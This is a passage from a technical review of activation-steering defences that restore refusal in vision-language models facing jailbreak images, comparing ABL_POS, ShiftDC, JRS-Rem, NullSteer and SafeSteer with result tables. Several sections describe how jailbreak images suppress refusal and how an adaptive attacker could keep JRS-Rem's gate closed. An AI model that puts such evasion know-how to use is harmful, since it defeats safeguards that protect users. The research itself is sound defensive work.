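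Another option is to select tokens by attribution, which means estimating how much each token contributes to the output. GrAInS, a steering method for text-only and vision-language models, does this. ASTRA also uses attribution, but only to compute its direction. Attribution could help when the harm is in a small part of a picture, such as a line of writing. But it needs extra computation, and the selected tokens depend on which output the researcher analyzes.

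### Harmfulness and refusal at different tokens

Chat models wrap each request in a template that adds a few fixed tokens after it to mark the end of the user's turn, so the last token of a prompt usually belongs to the template. *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (Zhao, Huang and colleagues, 2025) examines what three text-only models encode at the last token of the request and at the last token of the template. Both tokens can draw on the whole request, so any difference comes from the processing in between.

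They began by deleting the template tokens that follow the request, leaving the request itself unchanged. On harmful requests from AdvBench, a standard set, the refusal rate fell from 100% to 85.3% for Llama 2 7B, from 98% to 81.3% for Qwen2 7B and from 96% to 58.9% for Llama 3 8B. A good part of the refusal in these models therefore seems to form while they process the template's closing tokens.

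To find out what each position encodes, Zhao and colleagues computed two average activations at each layer, one for harmful requests that the model refused and one for harmless requests that it answered. They then checked which average was closer to the activations for the model's mistakes, which were harmful requests that it answered and harmless requests that it refused. An answered harmful request should be closer to the refused harmful requests if the position encodes harmfulness, and closer to the answered harmless requests if it encodes refusal.

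The misbehaving cases mostly grouped by harmfulness at the last token of the request. At the last token of the template, they grouped by whether the model refused, although in Llama 2 they did so only in the later layers. The comparison averages over many requests and assigns each group to the nearer of two centres, so it shows which property dominates at a position but doesn't rule out traces of the other.

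In a second experiment, Zhao and colleagues tested whether the two directions have different effects. They took harmless requests and appended a question asking whether the request could cause harm, which the model normally answers with no. The model tended to answer yes when they added the harmfulness direction, taken from the last token of the request, but still tended to answer no when they added the refusal direction, taken from the end of the template. This is better evidence than the grouping, because the two edits produced opposite answers to the same question.

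These results bear on a disagreement between Zou and colleagues, who think the model misjudges the request, and Wei and colleagues, who think it recognises the harm but fails to refuse. Both groups read activations at the last token. In a chat template, this is normally the position where Zhao and colleagues found that activations mostly represent refusal. Zou and colleagues' text-trained probe labelled most harmful image prompts as safe, but if activations at this position mainly reflect whether the model is about to refuse, the probe may have detected only that the model was going to answer.

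But the division between the two positions can't be complete. Wei and colleagues could separate harmful prompts that the model answered from harmless ones at the last token, so some information about harm (or about the style of the two data sets) remains there. Zhao and colleagues also didn't test any model with images. A simple check would be to repeat the probes of Zou and colleagues at the last word of the request. If the probes separated harmful image prompts from harmless ones there, that would strongly support the recognition account.

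The answer would also affect where to edit. If an image mainly suppresses refusal, the last token of the prompt is a sensible place to correct this. If it makes the model misclassify the request, an edit at the last word of the request might work better, because the template tokens would then attend to the corrected activation and refusal could form as usual. None of the three published defences edits the last word of the request.

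### How much editing the output tolerates

Editing more tokens makes an intervention stronger, so a strength that is harmless at one token can do severe damage when applied across a whole prompt. Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) give a rough idea of the difference in *The Cylindrical Representation Hypothesis for Language Model Steering*. They added vectors for concepts such as "HTML/CSS attributes" to the activations of two text-only models and raised the strength until the text became corrupted or incoherent in most cases.

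| Tokens edited | Gemma 2B | Llama 2 7B |
|---|---|---|
| All tokens | 3 | 3 |
| All prompt tokens | 5 | 5 |
| Last prompt token | 50 | 80 |
| All output tokens | 50 | 80 |

The limits are given as multiples of the concept vector, which is the average difference between activations with and without the concept. The limit was 10 to 16 times higher for the last prompt token than for the full set of prompt tokens. An edit at the last prompt token may also need more strength to have any effect, so the higher limit doesn't make it a better place to edit. Gao and colleagues set these coarse limits by inspection to make their tests comparable. The answers in their tests were at most 32 tokens long, which may make edits to the output tokens look better than they are. They also measured every vector at the last prompt token, so the vectors may fit that position best.

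They added concepts, whereas an image defence removes part of a shift, so their limits don't carry over directly. But they show why a paper needs to specify which tokens it edits. ShiftDC corrects the last token's activation and passes the result to the later layers. CMRM edits the last token at all layers. JRS-Rem edits it at the first decoding step, at every layer where the shift exceeds the method's threshold.

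Yin and colleagues do not say which token positions they edit in ABL_POS or in the edits they compare with it. Their formula has one activation per prompt and layer, which suggests a single position, probably the last. But the formula would look the same if their code subtracted the vector from every token at that layer. The small effect on multiple-choice accuracy would be more impressive if they edited every token, because the edit would also have changed all the image tokens. Editing only the last token would have left the image tokens unchanged, and later tokens could still attend to them.

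### The effect grows with depth

Yin and colleagues edited one layer at a time, testing early, middle and late layers roughly a quarter, half and three-quarters of the way through each model. The table gives the lift from ABL_POS, which is the number of percentage points the edit adds to the refusal rate on jailbreak images.

| Model | Layers tested | Early | Middle | Late |
|---|---|---|---|---|
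| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 8, 16, 24 | +6 | +46 | +69 |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B | 10, 20, 30 | +6 | +28 | +54 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 7, 14, 21 | +12 | +23 | +62 |
| Qwen2-VL-2B | 6, 14, 22 | +6 | +52 | +79 |
| Pixtral-12B | 10, 20, 30 | +29 | +69 | +70 |

In all five models, the lift rose from the early layer to the middle layer and again to the late layer. At the early layers it was so small that it was hard to tell from the effect of a random vector of the same length. After correcting for 15 comparisons, the lift still exceeded the random control at every middle and late layer, but at only one early layer, Pixtral's.

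With only three depths per model, the shape of the curve is uncertain. Each figure comes from 47 to 65 prompts, so Pixtral's middle and late layers are effectively tied. In a second run, which Yin and colleagues used to compare defences, the lifts were mostly smaller and the order was less regular. LLaVA-1.5-13B gained 12 points at both its early and middle layers and 15 at its late one, while Pixtral gained 60 points at its middle layer and 53 at its late one. Every model still gained more at its late layer than at its early one. It is unclear from these data whether the effect keeps growing in the last quarter of the network.

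Later layers also worked better for directions other than the average image shift. In the second run, the text refusal direction ("CMRM-like") and the jailbreak-specific direction ("ShiftDC-like") both gave a larger lift at the late layer than at the early one in all five models. With the jailbreak-specific direction, moving from the early layer to the late one raised the lift from 6 points to 69 in Qwen2-VL-2B and from −9 to 32 in Pixtral.

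A cleaner estimate of the direction does not explain the late layer's larger effect either. Yin and colleagues report a ratio that measures how much of the image shift is shared across prompts. It was higher at the early layer than at the late one in every model, falling from 0.94 to 0.68 in Qwen2.5-VL-7B. Removing the shift therefore had the least effect at the layers where it was most consistent across prompts.

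A likely reason is that the model can rebuild the shift after an early edit. If the edit covers only the last token, every later layer still attends to the unedited image tokens and can add their influence back. In a 32-layer model, 24 layers remain after an edit at layer 8, compared with eight after an edit at layer 24. Measuring the shift again a few layers above each edit would test this explanation.

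The size of the edit may also contribute to the result. Yin and colleagues scale it to the length of each prompt's image shift at the edited layer, so if the shift gets longer with depth, edits at later layers are larger. A longer step along a useful direction could well do more than a shorter one, but size alone can't explain the result, because random vectors of the same length did almost nothing at any depth.

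The refusal measure may also favour late layers. The main test is for refusal phrases at the first output step, and a late edit acts close to the output. Such an edit might make an apology more likely without much changing how the model handles the rest of the request. Scoring full answers at each layer would show whether late edits produce lasting refusals.

On this evidence, the middle and late layers are still the better choice for a single edit. The late layers showed no clear extra loss of multiple-choice accuracy.

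### One layer or many

JRS-Rem chooses which layers to edit separately for each prompt. It edits every layer where the part of the image shift along the jailbreak direction exceeds 0.2 times the length of the whole shift. Wei and colleagues found that this ratio tends to exceed 0.3 for prompts that jailbreak the model and to stay below 0.1 for harmless ones. The two kinds of prompt differ most in the middle and deep layers, so most of the edits should fall there.

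Editing many layers gives the model less chance to rebuild the shift, but it can also remove the same shift more than once. Suppose an image moves an activation by 2 along some direction at layer 10, and by 3 in total at layer 11. Subtracting 2 at layer 10 leaves a shift of only 1 at layer 11, because the residual stream carries the edit forward. If the method then subtracts the full 3 measured in an unedited run, the activation ends up 2 below its text-only value.

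The edits could accumulate across layers in JRS-Rem, which estimates the shift from two extra passes through the model, and in CMRM, which also measures its vectors without the edit in place. This would require neighbouring layers to have similar directions. The published formulas can also be read as replacing each layer's activation with a corrected copy of the unedited one, in which case nothing would accumulate.

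The evidence is mixed on whether edits at many layers add up and overshoot. Liu and colleagues, who introduced CMRM, plotted activations at the top layer of LLaVA-1.5-7B. At normal strength the edited activations lay close to the text-only ones, which is evidence against a large overshoot. At twice that strength they overshot and the model malfunctioned. Gao and colleagues could multiply their vectors by 50 or more at the last prompt token before the text broke down, but they edited one layer at a time. The two sets of vectors differ in length and meaning, so the difference in tolerated strength is only weak evidence that edits at many layers add up.

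Liu and colleagues also varied the range of layers that CMRM edits and measured how often two models gave unsafe answers on VLSafe. Without a defence, the rates were 61.53% for LLaVA-1.5-7B and 57.09% for ShareGPT4V.

| Layers edited | LLaVA-1.5-7B | ShareGPT4V |
|---|---|---|
| 1–32 | 4.32% | 1.91% |
| 3–32 | 4.68% | 2.69% |
| 1–30 | 5.77% | 3.23% |
| 4–28 | 10.18% | 2.25% |
| 5–24 | 16.94% | 3.49% |

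They conclude that the best results require editing all layers. That is a fair reading for LLaVA, where leaving out 12 of the 32 layers roughly quadrupled the unsafe rate. The same change raised ShareGPT4V's unsafe rate by less than two points, even though both models use the CLIP image encoder and the Vicuna language model. Editing 20 layers was enough to prevent most of the unsafe answers in both models. Every range they tried included layers 5 to 24, so we can't tell from this experiment how well editing only a few late layers would work.

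A direct test would apply one direction to the same prompts, first at a single layer and then at many. The existing results don't allow that comparison. JRS-Rem removed most successful attacks on LLaVA-1.5-7B, and ABL_POS at layer 16 closed 55% of the gap between the refusal rates with and without an image, but the two studies used different directions, prompts and ways of scoring answers.

### Is refusal local or spread out?

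Research on text-only models suggests that a change at one layer can trigger refusal, but that the refusal signal is spread more widely across layers. A defence that targets only a few layers may therefore miss part of the signal.

Arditi and colleagues suppressed refusal by removing the refusal direction at every layer and every token position, so that no part of the model could write it back into the residual stream. To make models refuse harmless requests, they added the direction at every token position but at only one layer. This difference makes sense if many layers can contribute to refusal, because suppressing it then requires blocking all of them, while a strong enough signal added at one layer can carry through to the output.

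Image defences try to restore refusal, so they are more like adding the direction than removing it. This is a reason to expect a single-layer edit to work, as it did for Yin and colleagues at the middle and late layers. But the image tokens stay in the prompt and continue to affect later layers, so an image defence also has to overcome interference that doesn't occur in a text-only model.

The template experiment by Zhao and colleagues also suggests redundancy across tokens. The closing tokens of the template strengthen refusal, but without them the three models still refused between 59% and 85% of harmful requests.

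The depth at which refusal becomes readable also varies between models. At the end of the template, the misbehaving requests clustered by whether the model refused them from the early layers on in Llama 3 and Qwen2, but only later in Llama 2. Even where refusal is readable, an edit may not restore it. Applying ABL_POS at an early layer of Qwen2-VL-2B, which belongs to the Qwen2 family, gained only 6 points, the same as for LLaVA-1.5-7B. Probe accuracy is therefore a poor way to choose a layer, and a developer would do better to try the edit at several depths on held-out prompts.

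## Setting the size of the edit and when to apply it

Besides a direction and a layer, a defence needs rules for how far to move the activation and which prompts to edit. An edit that is too small won't stop the attack, but one that is too large or applied to every prompt may spoil the answers to harmless questions. The published defences use different rules, which can produce very different edits on the same prompt.

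### Three rules

| Defence | Edited activation | Prompts it edits |
|---|---|---|
| ABL_POS | $h' = h - \alpha\,\lVert \Delta h \rVert\, r_{\text{shift}}$ | All prompts with an image |
| ShiftDC | $h' = h - (\Delta h \cdot \hat{s})\,\hat{s}$ | All prompts with an image |
| JRS-Rem | $h' = h - (\Delta h \cdot d)\,d$ | Those where $(\Delta h \cdot d) / \lVert \Delta h \rVert > 0.2$ |

Here $r_{\text{shift}}$ is the average direction of the image shift, $\hat{s}$ is the safety direction scaled to length 1, and $d$ is the jailbreak direction. The strength $\alpha$ is normally 1.

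ABL_POS, the edit that Yin and colleagues propose, depends on the length of a prompt's image shift but not on its direction, so two prompts with equally long shifts get the same edit. ShiftDC (Zou and colleagues) and JRS-Rem each remove only the part of the shift that lies along the method's own direction, so the size of the edit varies with the prompt. If an image moves the activation at right angles to that direction, they make no edit.

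JRS-Rem uses a threshold as a gate, applying the edit only when what Wei and colleagues call the normalised shift is large enough. The normalised shift equals the cosine between the shift and the jailbreak direction $d$, so the edit applies only when the shift points within about 78 degrees of $d$.

The gate also prevents an error that ShiftDC can introduce. When a picture makes a request look more harmful than its caption did, the projection on the safety direction is negative. ShiftDC would subtract this projection, moving the activation back towards harmless requests and removing caution that the picture had rightly added. JRS-Rem leaves such a prompt unchanged because a negative value never passes the threshold.

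ABL_POS needs the least computation of the three methods. It measures the length of the shift with one extra pass through the model, without the image. JRS-Rem needs two extra passes, and ShiftDC needs a caption and one extra pass.

### An example in two dimensions

Suppose the activation for a harmful request is (2, 1) as plain text and (5, 3) with an image. The image shift is (3, 2), with length 3.61. Let the jailbreak direction be (1, 0), and assume for simplicity that ShiftDC's direction is the same. The shift's projection onto this direction is 3, and the normalised shift is 3 / 3.61 = 0.83, well above the threshold. Both defences subtract 3 from the first coordinate, which gives (2, 3). This returns the first coordinate to its text-only value but leaves the image's shift of 2 in the second.

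For ABL_POS, let the average shift direction be (0.8, 0.6). Subtracting 3.61 times this direction gives about (2.1, 0.8), which is close to the text-only activation in both coordinates, so the edit removes nearly everything the image contributed.

Suppose a harmless request has the same text-only activation and an image shift of (0.3, 2.9). Its normalised shift is only 0.10, so JRS-Rem makes no edit. ShiftDC subtracts 0.3. ABL_POS subtracts the shift's full length, 2.92, almost as much as for the harmful request.

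| | Harmful request | Harmless request |
|---|---|---|
| Text only | (2, 1) | (2, 1) |
| With image | (5, 3) | (2.3, 3.9) |
| After ABL_POS | (2.1, 0.8) | (0.0, 2.2) |
| After ShiftDC | (2, 3) | (2, 3.9) |
| After JRS-Rem | (2, 3) | (2.3, 3.9) |

ABL_POS has two unwanted effects on the harmless request. It removes more than half of what the image added to the second coordinate, and it lowers the first coordinate from 2.3 to about 0, well below the text-only value of 2. If low values of the first coordinate mean refusal, the model is now closer to refusing this request than it was without the image.

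Whether this matters in practice depends on how much a real model's activations can change before its answer does. Activations have thousands of dimensions, and the answer may stay the same even when they change a lot. The example shows only that ABL_POS has no built-in protection for harmless prompts, whereas the other two rules have some.

### Subtracting the full length overshoots

ABL_POS did well on the harmful request because that shift pointed almost exactly along the average direction, with a cosine of 0.998. Real shifts are less closely aligned with it. At layer 16 of LLaVA-1.5-7B, the mean cosine is 0.68, the same as for the harmless request in the example. On average, then, the shift's component along $r_{\text{shift}}$ is only about two-thirds of the length that ABL_POS subtracts. Subtracting the rest pushes the activation past its text-only value along $r_{\text{shift}}$.

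A little geometry shows how much this costs. If a shift has cosine $c$ with the average direction, subtracting its full length leaves the activation at a distance of

$$\lVert \Delta h \rVert \sqrt{2 - 2c}$$

from the text-only activation. For $c = 0.68$ this is 0.80 times the original distance. Removing only the projection would leave 0.73 times the distance, with a smaller edit. For any prompt with a cosine below 0.5, subtracting the full length takes the activation further from its text-only value than the image did.

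The real overshoot is uncertain because the published formula scales the edit by the shift that a harmless image causes, but the test prompts contain jailbreak images. A deployed defence would have only the user's image, and Yin and colleagues' remarks on the computation required suggest that it would measure the shift from that image. Jailbreak images cause longer shifts at this layer, so if the experiments used the harmless-image length, the overshoot on attacks was smaller than these figures imply.

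For the accuracy tests on harmless questions, Yin and colleagues use another scale. They subtract the same amount for every question, which is the average length measured on the calibration prompts. This saves the extra pass, but their refusal and accuracy results therefore come from slightly different edits.

### How refusal changes with strength

To check that $\alpha = 1$ was a reasonable choice, Yin and colleagues tried eight strengths on LLaVA-1.5-7B at layer 16, with 40 jailbreak-image prompts.

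| Strength | Refusals among 40 prompts | Refusal rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 0.100 |
| 0.25 | 4 | 0.100 |
| 0.5 | 5 | 0.125 |
| 0.75 | 7 | 0.175 |
| 1.0 | 13 | 0.325 |
| 1.25 | 17 | 0.425 |
| 1.5 | 23 | 0.575 |
| 2.0 | 29 | 0.725 |

In their figures, refusals rose from 13 of 40 prompts at strength 1.0 to 23 at 1.5, and then to 29 at twice the standard strength, which doesn't support their description of a plateau between 1.0 and 1.5. The standard strength is on a steep part of the curve, so a modest change in strength changes the refusal rate a lot. The rate of 0.325 (13 of 40) is also far below the 0.619 that they report for the same model, layer and strength in their main test. With samples of 40 and 63 prompts, chance is unlikely to explain so large a gap, so the shape of this curve is probably more reliable than its height.

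Because the mean cosine is 0.68, a strength of about 0.68 should cancel the average shift along $r_{\text{shift}}$. But at 0.75, just past that point, the model refused only 7 of the 40 prompts, compared with 4 without the edit. Most of the increase in refusals came at higher strengths, where the activation has probably gone beyond its text-only value. This suggests that ABL_POS works at least partly by pushing the model towards refusal, rather than just by undoing the effect of the image. However, jailbreak images cause longer shifts, and cancelling those could take a strength closer to 1, which would also explain the result. Measuring the edited activations along $r_{\text{shift}}$ would distinguish between these explanations.

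If the edit pushes the model towards refusal, higher strengths should also make it refuse more harmless requests. The sweep can't show this because it recorded only refusals of harmful prompts. It also had no random control at the higher strengths. Raising the strength to 2 based on this curve would therefore be a mistake, especially since LLaVA-1.5-7B malfunctioned when CMRM, which edits every layer, was applied at twice its normal strength.

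Wei and colleagues ran a similar sweep for JRS-Rem on LLaVA-1.5-7B, multiplying the component they remove by a strength between 0 and 1. On HADES prompts, attack success fell from 84.9% with no edit to 46.2% at strength 0.5, 20.3% at 0.8 and 12.4% at 1. The corresponding rates on MM-SafetyBench were 81.4%, 52.5%, 19.4% and 11.7%. Removing an equally large component along a random direction left the rates at 84.2% on HADES and 81.7% on MM-SafetyBench, so the size of the edit alone doesn't explain the effect.

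In this sweep, a strength of 1 removes exactly the measured shift along the jailbreak direction, and a strength of 0.8 already gave nearly 90% of the total improvement on HADES. So JRS-Rem gets most of its effect at a strength meant to remove no more than the measured shift, whereas ABL_POS had little effect at the strength that should have cancelled the average shift. The most likely reason is that the jailbreak direction is more closely tied to refusal than the average image shift is. But JRS-Rem also edits several layers, where corrections might add up, and the two groups scored refusal differently. Wei and colleagues didn't test strengths above 1, so their results don't show whether a larger edit would have stopped the remaining attacks.

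In their test, pushing refused prompts along $d$ by half the average shift of a successful jailbreak was enough to produce the 67.7% success rate, and going beyond the full average added almost nothing. A defence that removes only half of the shift therefore leaves many attacks working, which fits the 46.2% success rate at strength 0.5.

### Gates based on length and on direction

Yin and colleagues also tried a gate, which applies ABL_POS only when a prompt's image shift is longer than the median shift in the calibration set. They suggest it for developers who want fewer edits on ordinary traffic. They report that the gate hardly changes the edit's effect on refusal. Averaged over the nine combinations of model and layer from LLaVA and Pixtral, the edit raised the refusal rate by 0.216 with the gate and 0.219 without it.

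The comparison figure appears to be wrong. In the paper's table of results, those nine combinations average about 0.27 without the gate, and 0.219 is the average for all 15 combinations. If the gated figure also covers all 15, the gate barely reduces the benefit. If it covers only nine, the gate reduces the benefit by about a fifth. It is unclear from the published numbers which is right.

The length of the shift is also a questionable basis for a gate. It works only if attacks cause longer shifts than ordinary images do, and a harmless question about a complicated picture might also cause a long shift. The calibration prompts are harmful requests with harmless images, and half of them exceed the median by definition. The paper doesn't report how often the gate opens on ordinary questions or how it affects accuracy on them. In the two-dimensional example, a threshold of 3 would narrowly separate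 the harmful request (3.61) from the harmless one (2.92).

The direction-based gate in JRS-Rem separates the same two requests, with values of 0.83 and 0.10. Real prompts are closer together, but jailbreaks are usually above 0.3 and harmless prompts below 0.1, so a threshold of 0.2 still separates them. Lower thresholds stopped few additional attacks and somewhat reduced accuracy on harmless questions. Even without the gate, a harmless prompt at 0.1 would lose a component only a tenth as long as its image shift, while ABL_POS subtracts ten times as much from the same prompt.

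An attacker who knows about this gate might try to keep it closed. Because the gate measures a ratio, an image could do this by adding movement in other directions, without reducing its shift along the jailbreak direction. A shift of (3, 15) still has a projection of 3, as in the example, but its length is 15.3, so its normalised value falls to 0.196 and JRS-Rem would leave it unchanged.

The image patch that Wei and colleagues optimised against their own defence could have exploited this. It covered the top quarter of the image, and the optimisation penalised any normalised shift above 0.18 at a monitored layer. On 100 HADES prompts, attack success was 14%, 6% and 12% for the three penalty sizes they tried, compared with 12% for a patch optimised without regard to the defence and 79% for that same patch on the undefended model. They scored each patch on the prompts they had used to optimise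 it, which favours the attacker, so the results are encouraging, but they cover only one kind of attack on one model. An attacker who could change the whole image would have more freedom to dilute the shift.

None of these studies compares the three rules along the same direction. Yin and colleagues keep the size of the edit fixed and vary the direction, while the other groups test complete defences that differ in both respects. The case for removing only the projection therefore rests mainly on geometry and on JRS-Rem's own results.

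### NullSteer: an edit that vanishes on harmless examples

Another way to protect harmless prompts is to build the protection into the edit, so that it needs no threshold. NullSteer, from *Principled Steering via Null-space Projection for Jailbreak Defense in Vision-Language Models*, does this with linear algebra. It first records the activations of some harmless prompts and finds the directions at right angles to all of them, which form the null space. A matrix $P$ keeps only the part of an activation that lies in this space. The edit is

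$$h' = h + \lambda\,\tilde{\Delta} P h,$$

where $\lambda$ is the strength and $\tilde{\Delta}$ is a second matrix, fitted by least squares so that harmful prompts move towards refusal. If $h$ is one of the recorded harmless activations, then $Ph = 0$ and the edit disappears.

In the two-dimensional example, suppose the only recorded harmless activation is (2.3, 3.9). $P$ maps it to zero. The harmful activation (5, 3) has a component of about 2.8 perpendicular to the harmless one, and $\tilde{\Delta}$ turns that component into a push towards refusal. The method works on the activation itself, so it doesn't need to run the prompt again without its image. Unlike the three rules above, it adds a push towards refusal instead of only removing the image's effect.

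The guarantee is exact only for the recorded activations and their linear combinations. A new harmless prompt will usually have some component in the null space, so it will be edited to some extent. This is a serious limit in theory. Accuracy on harmless questions stopped improving at about eight recorded prompts, but eight activations span at most eight of the 5,120 dimensions in LLaVA-1.5-13B, so $P$ still allows edits in nearly all of the space. If harmless prompts stay almost unchanged, their activations must either share a few dominant directions or receive small edits for some other reason.

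One term in the published formula for $\tilde{\Delta}$ also has the wrong sign. It should suppress harmful directions, which the method finds by hiding important parts of the image and measuring how the activation changes, but as printed it draws the edit towards them. The code presumably uses the correct sign. The term matters little, since leaving it out raised attack success on MiniGPT-4 only from 7.32% to 8.36%.

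The tests used images with pixels optimised to cause a jailbreak. When the attacker could change the pixels without limit, NullSteer reduced attack success from 53.64% to 7.32% on MiniGPT-4-13B, from 76.36% to 13.25% on Qwen2-VL-7B and from 53.64% to 10.25% on LLaVA-1.5-13B. ASTRA, the defence that Wang and colleagues derived from similar images, reduced it to 9.09%, 15.45% and 12.43% on the same models. NullSteer's advantage is about two points on each model, which is small for a set of 110 prompts. NullSteer was less effective against an attacker who knew the defence. With pixel changes of up to 64 steps out of 255, attack success on MiniGPT-4 was 19.3%, compared with 13.58% for an ordinary attack of the same size.

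Performance on harmless questions changed little. MMBench scores rose by less than one point on all three models, and MM-Vet scores changed by −1.4 to +1.7 points. In a sweep on MiniGPT-4, toxic output and jailbreaks declined as the strength $\lambda$ increased, while the MM-Vet score stayed stable. The best balance was at a strength of about 5. This sweep is better evidence than the ABL_POS sweep because it tested harmless questions and attacks at the same strengths. However, ASTRA also kept MMBench scores within a point of the original without a null space, so the results don't show that the null-space constraint is what protects harmless answers.

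### SafeSteer: a classifier sets the strength and the sign

In *SafeSteer*, Zeng, Liang and colleagues (2025) use a separate classifier to decide how to edit each prompt. To find the direction for a prompt, they add a written safety instruction as a prefix (beginning "As an AI assistant") and measure how it changes the activation. They then strengthen the part of this change that lies in a five-dimensional "safety subspace", computed in advance from many prompts, and weaken the rest, which they regard as mostly noise.

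The classifier is a small neural network that reads the last token's activations from several of the model's final layers and estimates the probability $p$ that the prompt is harmful. SafeSteer sets the strength to

$$\alpha = \alpha_{\text{init}}\,(2p - 1).$$

With $\alpha_{\text{init}} = 1$, the best value in their sweep on LLaVA-1.5-7B, a prompt that is certainly harmful gets a strength of 1, and one with $p = 0.5$ gets no edit. A prompt that is certainly harmless gets −1, which pushes the activation in the opposite direction. Zeng and colleagues intend this to make ordinary answers more informative. SafeSteer therefore edits harmless prompts as strongly as harmful ones, whereas NullSteer is designed to leave harmless prompts alone. At a strength of 1 or −1, the vector SafeSteer adds is as long as the activation, and it is applied for the first 30 output tokens.

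On LLaVA-1.5-7B, the average success rate across eight kinds of attack fell from 62.8% to 5.9%, with 40 prompts per attack and GPT-4o as the judge. It fell from 25.6% to 1.8% on MiniGPT-4-7B and from 24.4% to 3.7% on Qwen2.5-VL-7B. MM-Vet scores went from 28.1 to 29.8 on LLaVA, from 23.3 to 23.0 on MiniGPT-4 and from 52.6 to 52.5 on Qwen2.5-VL. The gain on LLaVA amounts to fewer than four fully correct answers out of 218, so it is weak evidence that the reversed edit improves ordinary answers.

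Zeng and colleagues also added the parts of the defence one at a time on LLaVA-1.5-7B.

| Defence | Attack success rate | MM-Vet score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 62.8% | 28.1 |
| Safety prefix on every prompt | 21.2% | 9.2 |
| Safety prefix only when the classifier finds harm | 21.2% | 27.8 |
| The same, plus the unrefined edit | 13.4% | 28.0 |
| The same, with the edit refined in the subspace | 10.9% | 29.7 |
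| Full SafeSteer, with strength set by $p$ | 5.9% | 29.8 |

The safety prefix and the classifier together account for almost three-quarters of the reduction in attack success. The activation edit accounts for the rest, lowering the success rate from 21.2% to 5.9%. The table also gives the clearest evidence in this research that it helps to choose when to intervene. The prefix on its own severely reduced the model's performance on ordinary questions, and applying it selectively recovered nearly all of that performance without letting more attacks through.

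The defence therefore depends heavily on the classifier. In tests, it separated attacks from MM-Vet questions almost perfectly, with an average AUC of at least 0.995 on each model. But this is an easy test, because MM-Vet questions look very different from jailbreak prompts. Harmless questions about weapons, drugs or crime would be a harder test. A missed attack is also worse for SafeSteer than for the other defences. If JRS-Rem misses an attack, its gate stays closed and the model is as vulnerable as it was before, whereas SafeSteer's edit pushes the model further away from refusal.

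## Measuring whether refusal returns

These edits restore refusal, but estimates of the effect vary widely with how researchers measure it. Yin and colleagues ran ABL_POS three times at the standard strength on layer 16 of LLaVA-1.5-7B and got refusal rates of 0.619, 0.349 and 0.325. Across their 15 combinations of model and layer, the edit raised the refusal rate by an average of 41 percentage points when they scored answers by keywords, but only 8 points when they used an AI judge. The published effects of JRS-Rem and ShiftDC are often larger, but they come from different prompts and scoring rules, and ShiftDC did much worse on one test set when a rival group ran it.

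### What a good test includes

The test prompts should not be used to compute the direction, because a direction can fit quirks of the prompts it came from. A test also needs the refusal rate on the same requests as plain text, to show how much refusal there is to restore, and the rate with the image but no edit, as a starting point.

Researchers also have to rule out that any large change to an activation would restore refusal. A disrupted model might apologize, for example, and the apology would be counted as a refusal. They can test this with a matched random control, an edit of the same size along a random direction. If the control restores as much refusal as the real edit, the choice of direction doesn't matter.

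A random direction is almost perpendicular to any direction the model uses, so this control mainly tests whether the model tolerates noise. A stricter control would use a direction from real data that is unrelated to images or safety, such as the average shift in activations from adding a harmless sentence to the prompt.

The conditions should also be compared on the same prompts in the same run. Zhang and colleagues, who measured how a blank image changes refusal, found that their models could answer the same prompt differently from run to run, even at settings meant to prevent this. They therefore collected the responses for both conditions in the same run and used McNemar's test, which counts only the prompts whose outcome changed between conditions. On Pixtral-12B, the blank image changed 37 of 100 outcomes from safe to harmful and 4 from harmful to safe. If the image had no effect, the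 two counts should be about equal.

The main tests of the three defences meet these standards to different degrees.

| | ABL_POS | ShiftDC | JRS-Rem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate test prompts | Yes, in the main experiment | Yes | Yes |
| Text-only rate | 100%, because the test kept only prompts refused as text | Given for MM-SafetyBench | Not given with the main results |
| Random control | All 15 combinations of model and layer | None | LLaVA-1.5-7B only |
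| Evidence of refusal | A refusal keyword at the first output step | A refusal phrase anywhere in the answer | A vote of one keyword list and two AI judges |

### The main experiment on LLaVA-1.5-7B

Yin and colleagues computed the average image shift for layer 16 of LLaVA-1.5-7B from 65 prompts and tested the edit on 63 others, each with a jailbreak image.

| Condition | Refusals among 63 prompts | Refusal rate |
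|---|---|---|
| Text only | 63 | 1.000 |
| Image, no edit | 10 | 0.159 |
| Image, ABL_POS | 39 | 0.619 |
| Image, random direction | 10 | 0.159 |

The edit raised the number of refusals from 10 to 39 out of 63 prompts, while a random edit of the same size left it at 10. With so few prompts, the 95% confidence interval for the refusal rate after the edit is wide, about 0.50 to 0.74, but still far above the control rate of about 0.16.

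A second measure is the cosine similarity between the model's scores for all possible first tokens and its scores for the text-only prompt. It was 0.823 with the image and no edit, 0.886 after ABL_POS and 0.814 after the random edit. ABL_POS therefore moved the output towards the text-only one, but only about a third of the way to a perfect match.

The text-only refusal rate is 1.000 because the researchers kept only prompts that the model refused as text. This selection doesn't bias the comparison between ABL_POS and the random edit, which used the same prompts, but it does exaggerate the effect of the image. No change to the prompt can raise a rate of 100%, and even a harmless rewording might lower it a little. The results also don't cover harmful requests that the model already answers as text.

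It is also unclear what "text only" means for FigStep and MM-SafetyBench, which supply about two-thirds of the study's prompts. In both sets the harmful content is usually in the picture, so removing the picture leaves a request that looks harmless or incomplete. A model might reply that it is sorry but can't see an image, which a keyword count would record as a refusal. Yin and colleagues may have used plain-text versions of the harmful questions instead, but they don't say so. If they only removed the pictures, some of the restored refusals could be replies about a missing image. The edited models could still answer ordinary questions about pictures, which is one reason to doubt this.

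### Results across models and test sets

Yin and colleagues repeated the experiment for all 15 combinations of model and layer. They counted the edit as better than the random control when the 95% confidence interval for the difference lay entirely above zero. The edit passed in 13 combinations, and in 11 after a Bonferroni correction, which requires stronger evidence for each comparison because one or two of the 15 could pass by luck. The random edits changed refusal rates by between −8 and +3 points, too little to explain the gains at the middle and late layers.

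The researchers also pooled the 15 combinations and broke down the refusal rates by test set.

| Test set | Prompts | Image, no edit | ABL_POS | Gain | Random | CMRM-like | ShiftDC-like |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FigStep | 171 | 0.409 | 0.655 | +0.246 | 0.409 | 0.561 | 0.725 |
| HADES | 99 | 0.313 | 0.515 | +0.202 | 0.303 | 0.495 | 0.596 |
| JailBreakV | 207 | 0.440 | 0.700 | +0.261 | 0.430 | 0.618 | 0.628 |
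| MM-SafetyBench | 410 | 0.046 | 0.220 | +0.173 | 0.032 | 0.185 | 0.283 |

ABL_POS raised refusal on all four sets, so no single kind of attack accounts for the result. It closed almost half of the gap to the text-only refusal rate on JailBreakV but less than a fifth on MM-SafetyBench, although the gains look similar. After the edit, the models still failed to refuse 78% of the MM-SafetyBench prompts.

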